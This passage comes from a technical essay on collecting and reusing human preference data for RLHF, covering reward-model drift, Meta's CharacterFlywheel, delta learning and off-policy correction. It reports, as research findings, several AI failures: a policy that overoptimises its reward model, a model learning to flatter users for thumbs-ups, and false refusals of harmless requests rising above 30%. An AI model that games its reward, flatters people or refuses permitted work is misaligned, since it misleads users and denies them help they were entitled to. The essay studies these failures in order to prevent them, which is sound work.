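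Such labels are much harder to learn from. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the labels correctly when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.3% when the difference was negligible. Suppose a label points the right way with probability p. The number of labels needed to establish a preference then grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

If the reward model's accuracy is a reasonable estimate of p, about 50 near-ties provide as much evidence as one clear preference. The true figure may be lower, since some of the errors come from the reward model itself.

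The average comparison also got longer, from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, counting the conversation so far. Meta was paying people to read nearly twice as much text for labels that were, on average, less informative. Similarly, Anthropic's reward models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores.

For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in the two strongest of its four grades of preference. If half the comparisons fell into the two weaker grades, the cost of each comparison used in training would double, from the earlier $3.75 to $7.50. Meta partly offset this loss by having labellers improve the winning answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The edited version ranks above the winner, and the winner above the loser, so one task produces three ordered pairs instead of one. The edited version also gives the model a better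 example than either of the original answers, but takes the labeller longer to produce.

### How a reward model scores on next month's data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chat model between January 2024 and April 2025. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger talk to AI characters that they or other people have created. The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024. The other eight followed over about nine months, roughly one every five weeks.

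Each cycle starts with conversations from the model in use. The team filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and limits how many come from any one character. Trained annotators then compare replies. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation and judge the last reply. In interactive annotation, they chat with the character themselves and judge its replies turn by turn. The team adds the new comparisons to the old ones and trains new reward models with 70 billion parameters. It also uses the reward models to select good replies to recent conversations for SFT. The policy goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team then checks the candidates with benchmarks, human side-by-side ratings and the reward models, and tests the best one on users.

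Nie and colleagues tested four generations of reward models on four batches of comparisons from 2024 to see how accurate older models were on newer data. Each model was trained on every batch up to its own date. Each cell of the table shows accuracy on static comparisons, then on interactive ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
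|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

The September reward model was 22.5 points better than chance on static comparisons from its own batch, but only 7.2 points better on the batch dated 25 days later. On the later interactive comparisons, it did no better than chance. Noisy labels can't fully explain those failures, because the December model predicted 63–67% of the same labels. Each time the team added a new batch, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 17 points over the previous reward model, and accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or improved slightly. Nie and colleagues attribute this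 compatibility between batches to stable annotation guidelines.

On this evidence, a developer that skipped one refresh would train against a reward model that barely predicts current preferences. But the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from changes in the policy. The batches also differed in their prompts and possibly their annotators, the product was changing, and the team revised some of the questions it asked annotators. Some replies came from other models in a fixed pool rather than the latest policy, and others were rewritten using prompts designed by experts.

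The pattern of the drop is another reason for caution. The September model lost most of its advantage on the next batch and then stayed at about the same level, with an accuracy of 0.558 in November and 0.575 in December. Peculiarities of individual batches fit this pattern better than gradual movement of the policy alone, which should have kept lowering accuracy as the months passed. The November model, which had learned from three batches, also did better on unseen December data (0.619) than either of its predecessors, so learning from several batches may make a reward model less dependent on the details of any one.

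A developer could separate these causes at modest cost by having the same labellers judge an old policy's and a new policy's answers to the same prompts in the same week, then testing one reward model on both sets. With 2,400 comparisons per set, as in the earlier side-by-side ratings, the labels would cost $14,400 at $3 each.

### Effects on users

Accuracy matters to the developer only if it leads to a better policy. Meta measured whether the policy improved with its seven-day A/B tests, typically on 10% of traffic for each model. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the baseline in both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised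 breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Fresh comparisons don't account for all of that improvement, because each version combined many changes. Adding image generation on request increased breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, and switching the reinforcement learning algorithm from online DPO to GRPO increased it by 1.52%.

One A/B test isolated the effect of training on newer conversations. The team trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on fresh prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. In this system, a prompt is an unfinished conversation that already contains several replies from the model the user was talking to, and the policy learns to write only the next reply. Older prompts contain replies from earlier models, so they train the policy to continue conversations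 it would no longer have.

The gain in depth is close to the gain from a whole successful version, but the test did not compare fresh human labels with old ones. The policy learned from a reward model's scores, so the fresh prompts needed no annotation. Part of the benefit of staying up to date may therefore come from recent prompts, which are much cheaper than recent comparisons. These prompts cost a company with millions of users little beyond filtering and storage, but a developer without a popular product has to pay people to write them.

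A model trained on fresh conversations can also pick up the previous model's habits. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it imitated the style of earlier replies in the prompts. The team now removes such patterns from the prompts as well.

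A small, targeted set of new data can greatly reduce a particular fault. One model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Its developers collected extra preference pairs to correct that bias and built SFT and DPO data from failures in live traffic. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. That is a much larger effect than that of a general refresh, but because the fixes were combined, the result doesn't show how much the new preference pairs contributed.

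Users also give free feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a reply. Nie and colleagues found these signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up when the model thanked them or wished them good night at the end of a conversation, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured flattery. The team used these predictions only to help choose replies for SFT, and the main reward still came from comparisons by trained annotators.

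### One label or three

Meta also tested whether it is worth paying three people to judge each pair. The team built three versions of the training data from the same triple-labelled pairs and trained a reward model on each. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models that score one reply at a time.

| Training labels | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
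| None from this set | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| All three labels per pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |

Collecting three times as many labels on the same pairs did not improve training. In testing, though, single labels were too noisy to show that the reward models had learned anything. This fits the earlier expectation that repeated labels are most useful in a test set.

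At $3 per label, tripling the labels on 40,000 training comparisons would add $240,000. A test set with 1,000 unanimous pairs would need about 5,000 labels and cost $15,000, assuming annotators are unanimous on 60% of pairs. Nie and colleagues warn that the result concerns how engaging a reply is, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### The failure of version 12

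Fresh data didn't prevent overoptimisation. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations from staff and data vendors, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable.

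The team then decided that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 kept within this limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is easy to apply, but it is based largely on one failure. The disagreement between the two win rates may be a more useful warning, because a developer can look for it without knowing in advance how high a score is too high. Emoji use had also jumped, but it had jumped in version 11 too, which was one of the most successful versions.

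Before the launch, human ratings had also shown smaller gains than the reward models did. Raters preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward models estimated 53.6–57.6%. Raters' preference for the chat model over GPT-4o rose from 37.4% with version 3 to 46.2% with version 7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rise corresponds to an average win rate of 52.3% for each version over the previous one, so the two sets of human ratings agree well. Four such steps give version 7 a 59% win rate over version 3. At the prices in the earlier ledger, four rounds would cost about $6.5 million, although Meta has not published what it spent.

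Repeated rounds also had side effects. False refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request, rose above 30% on internal conversations in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% in later versions. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. A lower math score may be acceptable in an app for chatting with characters, but a general assistant would need extra data or training to avoid it.

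Engagement is also a poor guide to safety, because people may talk longer to a model that flatters them or encourages a harmful plan. Meta handled safety separately, with classifiers, red-teaming and separate safety data, and the A/B results don't show whether fresh comparisons made the model safer. Fresh safety labels might help more than these figures suggest if the policy has developed a new unsafe behavior, or less if its refusals have hardly changed.

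### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole cycle while keeping the judge and its standards the same. The judge was a gold model with 7 billion parameters. For the policy and reward models, they used Pythia models, a family of small open language models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds used comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of policy training. They ran almost every variant eight times with different random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

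They varied how each round used what the previous rounds had produced.

| What carries over | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Best overall |
| | Sample from all rounds, same total as one round | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Use only the latest round | Much better than a single round of RLHF |
| Reward models | Use only the latest | As good as combining them when they were small |
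| | Average their scores or take the lowest | Close to pooling the data with the larger reward models |
| | Average their weights | Little different from using the latest |
| Policy | Restart from the SFT model | Most robust |
| | Start between the old starting point and the trained policy | Steady gains, but rarely recovered from severe overoptimisation |
| | Continue from the trained policy | Often failed |

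The effect of freshness is easiest to judge when the reward model learns from only the latest comparisons. In the fourth round, it learned from 1,000 comparisons, as in the first, and the policy again started from the SFT model. The main difference was that the answers being compared came from a policy that had already been through three rounds. The result was still clearly better than in the first round, so fresh answers helped even without more data. Pooling comparisons from all the rounds helped further, but by the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as many. When Wolf and colleagues drew the same total number from all the rounds, the advantage over using only the latest data was small, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data.

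The benefit of adding old comparisons is hard to extrapolate to larger rounds. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and each of these simulated rounds had only about 1,000. A developer with 40,000 comparisons per round may gain less.

Each round brought a smaller improvement than the last, and for most methods the gains had largely faded after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. The reward model's average score moved closer to the gold model's, but the two score distributions still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' rough estimate also points to diminishing returns, though the simulation wasn't designed to test that estimate precisely.

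Much of the benefit appeared at KL divergences that a cautious developer might avoid. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, which allowed such large divergences. After a single round, performance collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, while policies from later rounds still had positive gold scores there. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200. Ziegler and colleagues held their style policies at 6 or 10, but the figures aren't directly comparable because KL divergence grows with the length of an answer.

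The simulation also leaves out the difficulty people have in labeling near-ties. The gold model ranks a given pair of answers the same way every time, however close they are, so its labels stay consistent as the policy improves. Human labels become less reliable, as they did for Llama 2, so the gains from later rounds could fade sooner in practice.

### Combining old and new batches

Meta pooled old and new comparisons to train the reward models for both Llama 3 and the chat characters. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same approach for an agent that people asked to build towers. The team trained a reward model on human judgements of 55,000 attempts, then added judgements of the improved agent's attempts and trained again.

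Pooling makes reward-model training more expensive with every round, because each new reward model has to learn from all the data so far. If every round adds n comparisons, the reward model in round k trains on kn of them, and the total over K rounds is

$$n + 2n + \dots + Kn = \frac{nK(K+1)}{2}$$

If each round adds 40,000 comparisons and one pass over them costs $53, as calculated earlier, training the tenth reward model on all ten batches costs $530. Training all ten models this way costs about $2,900, compared with $530 if each used only its own batch. Even with four training runs per round to find good settings, pooling would cost under $12,000, while ten batches of labels at $150,000 each cost $1.5 million. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to discard old comparisons. A better reason is that the labels have become wrong, for example because the written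 rules have changed.

There is more reason to favour recent data for DPO than for reward models. In each round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons that passed its filter, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. A reward model can learn from an old pair what makes an answer good in general and apply it to new answers. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, which teaches the policy less if it would no longer write either of them. In the chat product, Meta used DPO only as a small patch before the main reinforcement learning.

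Fine-tuning a model on recent answers alone can make it lose abilities it had. For the third RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta used only the best answers sampled from the second version, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included top-scoring answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gave no figures.

The remaining choice is where the policy should start. In the simulation, a policy that continued from the previous round carried its faults with it. Its answers had also become less varied, which gave reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. Policies that overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that blends the weights of two models:

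$$\theta_{\text{next start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{previous start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

When η is 1, the policy continues from where it stopped. A smaller η pulls it back towards its previous starting point, which worked better than continuing, especially with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think this approach might match a full restart after more rounds.

The poor results from continuing are compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, in which measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy improved the results. Their policy was still improving when they moved the reference point. Moving it after the policy has overoptimised makes the faults harder to correct, because the penalty then discourages a return to the original behaviour.

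Restarting is also affordable for an ordinary RLHF round. In the earlier ledger, a policy-training run for a model with 70 billion parameters costs about $16,000, and continuing from the old policy could save only part of that. A run for a model ten times as large costs $160,000, so the saving is more attractive. A developer that continues from the old policy needs human ratings, or another measure independent of the reward model, to be confident that the policy was not already overoptimised.

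## When can old preference data be reused?

Many open models learn successfully from comparisons of answers that other models wrote. If a developer could reuse its own old comparisons in the same way, it could avoid one of the largest costs of a round. At the earlier prices, 40,000 new usable comparisons from general raters cost $150,000, while training a reward model on 40,000 old ones costs about $53.

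### Learning from other models' answers

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a large preference dataset for its open model without human labels. For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool and had each one answer. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

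Using prompts from the SFT stage, this process produced 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 on-policy pairs. On-policy here means only that one of the two answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Including such pairs gave better average benchmark results than using other models' answers alone. Only about one in six pairs was on-policy, so a small share of on-policy data may be enough to improve results.

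Older answers were less useful for training a stronger model. The final Tülu 3 preference mix beat UltraFeedback, an older public preference dataset, by 1.8 points when used to train the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points with the 70-billion one. The team suspects the gap widened because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70-billion one. The team also took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other existing datasets, generated new answers and labelled them again. Training on the new versions produced better models than training on the originals, but both the answers and the labels had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

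### Delta learning

Old answers can still improve a model that writes better ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between two answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because the model learned to imitate answers worse than its own. DPO on the preferred and rejected answers together raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

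A smaller experiment shows why the two methods differ. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, and it went far beyond the number in either example. This also shows how easily DPO can overdo a preference.

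In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT model but replaced its preference data. They paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, so they needed no judge. GPT-4o's judgments matched these labels on 80.5% of pairs. GPT-4o ratings for the original dataset had cost about $10,000, and having general raters label the 264,806 new pairs would have cost about $794,000 at $3 per pair.

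The table shows the results, including resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | Average on 11 benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 | 79.1 |

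The best of the cheap datasets matched the original on general skills but left the model easier to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 on resistance compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. The pairs may therefore have taught the trained model to prefer the answer that was worse at resisting jailbreaks. Tülu 3's own data also lowered resistance, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible. A developer that reuses data collected for general skills therefore has to repeat its safety tests, even if the benchmark scores are good.

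The size of the quality difference between the two answers in a pair matters too. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse than before. In those runs, both answers in each pair became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good answers. An old pair with a clear difference might therefore be more useful for training than a new pair of nearly equal answers, although they did not test that with human comparisons.

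### Why a weak pair can help a stronger model

Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one, written α, measures the model's accuracy. Preference training moves the student model towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. It begins to improve the student if

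$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

where α₀ belongs to the student, α_c to the stronger teacher and α_r to the weaker one. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so the overlap is usually small.

Suppose the student classifies 80% of points correctly and the teachers 70% and 60%. These accuracies correspond to cosines of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.096. If the student is right 95% of the time and the teachers stay the same, the left side falls to about 0.007. The useful signal is then about 14 times weaker, so a small overlap can cancel it. This is a reason to expect old pairs to lose value as the policy improves, even if all the labels are correct.

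In the theory, the teachers' errors are random. Real language models learn from similar text and tend to share errors, as the earlier ensemble experiments found, so the overlap may be larger in practice.

### When the policy learns to copy a style

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for Olmo 3. For the Instruct version, they paired preferred answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and added pairs judged by a GPT model. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the team limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

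Length is one of several ways to tell two models apart. If the same model always writes the preferred answer, the policy can learn to recognise that model's habits instead of better answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one such habit predicts the label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

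Here p_c is the share of the preferred model's answers that show the habit, and p_r is the same share for the rejected model. If 90% of the preferred model's answers contain bullet points and 30% of the rejected model's do, bullet points alone predict the label 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that rate.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on its original preference data, in which a language model had judged answers from many models. The average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When single pairs of models supplied the answers and the larger model's answer was always labelled as preferred, the average fell by 0.14 points. The policy still became much better at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones during training, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. For one pair of models, a classifier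 given only formatting features of answers to maths problems perfectly distinguished the two models' answers.

These results mostly contradict Geng and colleagues' findings and do little to explain them. Answer length may explain part of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777. In the Qwen3 pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. But their Olmo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and also did badly. When they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, the average gain improved for three of the four policies they tested, in one case from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

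Stored human comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem because either model's answer can win. Before reusing them, a developer should still check whether one model wrote most of the winning answers.

### The gap between online and offline training

Even when off-policy data gives good results, on-policy data might have given better ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, starting from the same original comparisons. Their offline version trained the policy directly on the stored pairs. The online version first trained a preference model on those pairs, then had the policy write new answers throughout training and used the preference model to pick the better ones. Both used the same loss function, a relative of DPO.

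A separate "gold" preference model judged the results on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both versions eventually overoptimised, but the online version generally won more often at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest differences for summaries and helpfulness.

The online version needed more computing but no additional human labels. This suggests using old comparisons to train a reward model that scores new answers, rather than running DPO on the old pairs directly.

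Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range of answers in the offline data nor their lower quality convincingly accounted for it, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred answer in a stored pair, but they wrote worse answers. Generating the offline pairs with a model close to the starting policy did help. The experiments used T5 models, which are much less capable than current chatbots, so the size of the gap may have changed.

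*CroCo* (2026) found a similar pattern. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from DPO on answers by another multilingual model, aya-3B. Training on its own answers worked better in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B answers worked well for training aya-3B itself, so *CroCo* attributes the gap to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality.

DPO also seems to generalise less well than an ordinary reward model. In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit ones, which score answers using the probability ratios in DPO's loss. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five unfamiliar datasets the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less in the worst case.

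DPO can even almost stop learning from a pair before the policy is likely to write the preferred answer. Suppose the policy gives a 500-token preferred answer a log-probability of −1,000, compared with about −250 for its own answers of that length. Training raises the preferred answer's log-probability to −940, which makes it about 10²⁶ times as likely as before, but the policy will still practically never write it. If β is 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed, the implicit reward margin has grown from 0 to 0.1 × 60 = 6. DPO's weight on the pair has therefore fallen from 0.5 to σ(−6) ≈ 0.0025, so learning from it almost stops.

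*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes this kind of stall for pairs in which both answers are far from what the policy would write. It proposes a round of SFT first to make the preferred answers more likely, much as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for borrowed comparisons. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the update vanishes for preferred answers the reference model would almost never give. That can't be true at the first step, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the stall can only begin once training has changed the policy.

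### Coverage

Old data covers a new policy if it contains enough examples of the kinds of answer the new policy will give. If a kind of answer appears in 1% of comparisons on average, a store of 40,000 will contain about 400 examples, and a reward model can learn something from them. If it appears in only 0.001%, the store will probably contain none, and the reward model will have to extrapolate from other kinds of answer.

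Answers from another model often work as preference data, partly because language models learn from similar text and often write similar answers. The other model's data may therefore cover much of what the policy would write. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* found that the answers most likely under a teacher model were also highly likely under every family of student models it tested.

Two updates of equal size can have different data needs, depending on whether the old comparisons cover the behaviour being changed. An update that makes answers shorter may need no new comparisons if the old data already includes short answers. If the model learns to search the web and cite pages, old comparisons can still show that people like accurate, well-organised answers, but they contain no judgements on whether a citation supports the claim beside it.

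Coverage alone isn't enough for DPO, as Tang and colleagues' results indicate, because the policy also has to learn to write the new answers.

### Replacing the base model

A developer that replaces the base model has to decide separately whether to keep the old comparisons and whether to keep the old reward model. Reusing comparisons across model families is common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, trained both a Llama and a Qwen model on the same five public preference datasets. Training on Geng and colleagues' best pairs also raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with Olmo 2's own preference data.

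Reusing the reward model is riskier. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real users. Scores corresponded well with how useful a reward model was for choosing the best of several finished answers. In RLHF, however, even with a high-scoring reward model, performance after training could fall significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

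This result makes it unsafe to choose a public reward model for training a policy by its score alone, or to keep an in-house reward model after switching to another family of base models. Malik and colleagues also found that different post-trained versions of the same base model produce reward models with different strengths. A developer can train new reward models on the old comparisons, starting from several checkpoints of the new model, which costs far less than collecting the comparisons again.

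In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney and colleagues took rewards learned alongside one simulated agent and used them to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent often failed, even when the original had done well. While an agent and its reward model learn together, new comparisons keep correcting the reward for whatever that agent does. A new agent may try things the first one never did, or had stopped doing before the last comparisons. How badly the new agent failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

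This failure should be less likely for a language model, which doesn't start from random behaviour. But the same reasoning favours keeping comparisons from every stage of training, because a new policy may at first produce bad answers that an old policy stopped producing long ago.

### Correcting for the shift without new labels

When the old data contains only a few of the new answers, a developer can give those few more weight. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), from Ackermann and colleagues, does this using the probability ratios from the earlier formula for distribution shift.

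The method builds on the point made earlier that a reward model learns only the best approximation for the answers in its training data. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit people's preferences on the starting policy's answers, and θ* the ones that fit best on the current policy's answers. By definition, θ° can't do better than θ* on the current answers:

$$L_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\text{current}}(\theta^*)$$

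The two sides are generally equal only until the first policy update. After that, more labels on the starting policy's answers bring the reward model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.

OCRM pauses training after many policy updates, reweights the old comparisons, retrains the reward model on them, and then resumes policy training. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers.

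| Policy | Task | Standard RLHF | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B | Chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries but only about three points for the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because standard RLHF did unusually badly with that model and even DPO reached 64.8%.

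Reweighting accounts for only part of these gains. In the earlier single-run comparison, moving the KL reference point alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method added. The weights also differed very little, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power of 0.001. A pair that the new policy was a million times as likely to produce as the old one counted at most 1.4% more.

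They flattened the weights because a few very large ones would make the reward model depend on a handful of comparisons. A standard formula for the effective number of examples shows the problem:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

In the earlier example, the rare kind of answer made up 1% of the old comparisons and had a weight of 60, while the common kind had a weight of 0.4. These weights make 40,000 comparisons worth only about 1,100 equally weighted ones. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the weights more equal keeps more of the data in use but corrects less of the shift.

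OCRM also needs the probability that the old policy assigned to each stored answer. A developer can easily save these probabilities when it collects the comparisons, but it can't calculate them for public data from unknown or withdrawn models.

MetaRM, which Dou and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, instead uses unlabelled answers from the new policy. It first temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for different new answers to the same prompt. It then measures how badly the adjusted model predicts the old human labels, and uses that error to update the original model. Repeating this favours reward models that distinguish between new answers and still agree with the old judgements. Dou and colleagues report that this made reward models better at telling new answers apart over several rounds of RLHF.

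Spreading out the scores doesn't show which of two new answers people would prefer. MetaRM and OCRM both rely entirely on the old labels for that. If the old data contains no answers with citations, OCRM has no relevant examples to weight more heavily, and MetaRM could score a well-formatted false citation well above a plain correct one. Correcting that error requires a new judgement, from a person or another source.

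### Conditions for reuse

The table assumes that the developer's written rules haven't changed, since a rule change can make even a perfectly covered label wrong.

| Situation | Reuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a reward model for a policy whose answers resemble the old ones | Safe | Pooling old and new batches worked best in the simulated rounds |
| DPO for general skills, on judged answers from many models | Safe, but some on-policy pairs help | *Tulu 3* |
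| DPO on pairs from one stronger and one weaker model | Doubtful | It worked for Geng and colleagues but not for Curci and colleagues |
| DPO on answers the policy would rarely write | Doubtful; a reward model is the better use | Tang and colleagues; *CroCo* |
| General-purpose pairs where safety matters | Doubtful until the developer repeats its safety tests | Jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 |
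| Reweighting after a large shift | Doubtful | 40,000 comparisons can shrink to an effective 1,100 |
| Old reward model with a policy from another lineage | Wrong; retrain it on the old comparisons | Malik and colleagues |
| Kinds of answer absent from the old data | Wrong | Neither OCRM nor MetaRM adds new judgements |

In doubtful cases, a developer can test the old data by having general raters judge 2,400 pairs of the new policy's answers, which costs $7,200 at the earlier price. If a reward model trained on the old data predicts those judgements about as well as it predicts held-out old ones, the developer can put off a $150,000 order. If it fails mainly on one kind of answer, the developer can buy comparisons of only that kind.

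## What happens to preference labels when the written rules change?

When a rule change makes stored labels wrong, a reward model trained on them accurately learns the old rule. Reweighting the data for distribution shift doesn't correct the labels.

### When old and new labels conflict

Suppose a developer has 8,000 comparisons on one kind of request, each between a refusal and a helpful answer. Labellers preferred the refusal every time, because the rules then required it. The developer relaxes the rule and collects 2,000 new comparisons in which labellers prefer the helpful answer. Let d be the refusal's score minus the helpful answer's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, training minimises

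$$-8{,}000 \log \sigma(d) - 2{,}000 \log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 8,000/10,000 = 0.8, which gives d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward model therefore still scores refusal higher, although every label collected under the current rule marks the other response as better.

Policy training exaggerates this. Under the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a score advantage of ln 4 multiplies the odds of refusing by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A policy that started out equally likely to refuse or help would end up refusing almost every time, even though a fifth of the labels favour helping.

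The developer can outweigh the old labels, remove them or relabel them. The costs below use the earlier $3.75 per usable comparison.

| Action | Labels for refusal | Labels for helping | Reward model's prediction | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% prefer refusal | $0 |
| Buy 6,000 more new labels | 8,000 | 8,000 | Even | $22,500 |
| Buy 30,000 more new labels | 8,000 | 32,000 | 80% prefer helping | $112,500 |
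| Find and remove 90% of the old labels | 800 | 2,000 | 71% prefer helping | $0 |
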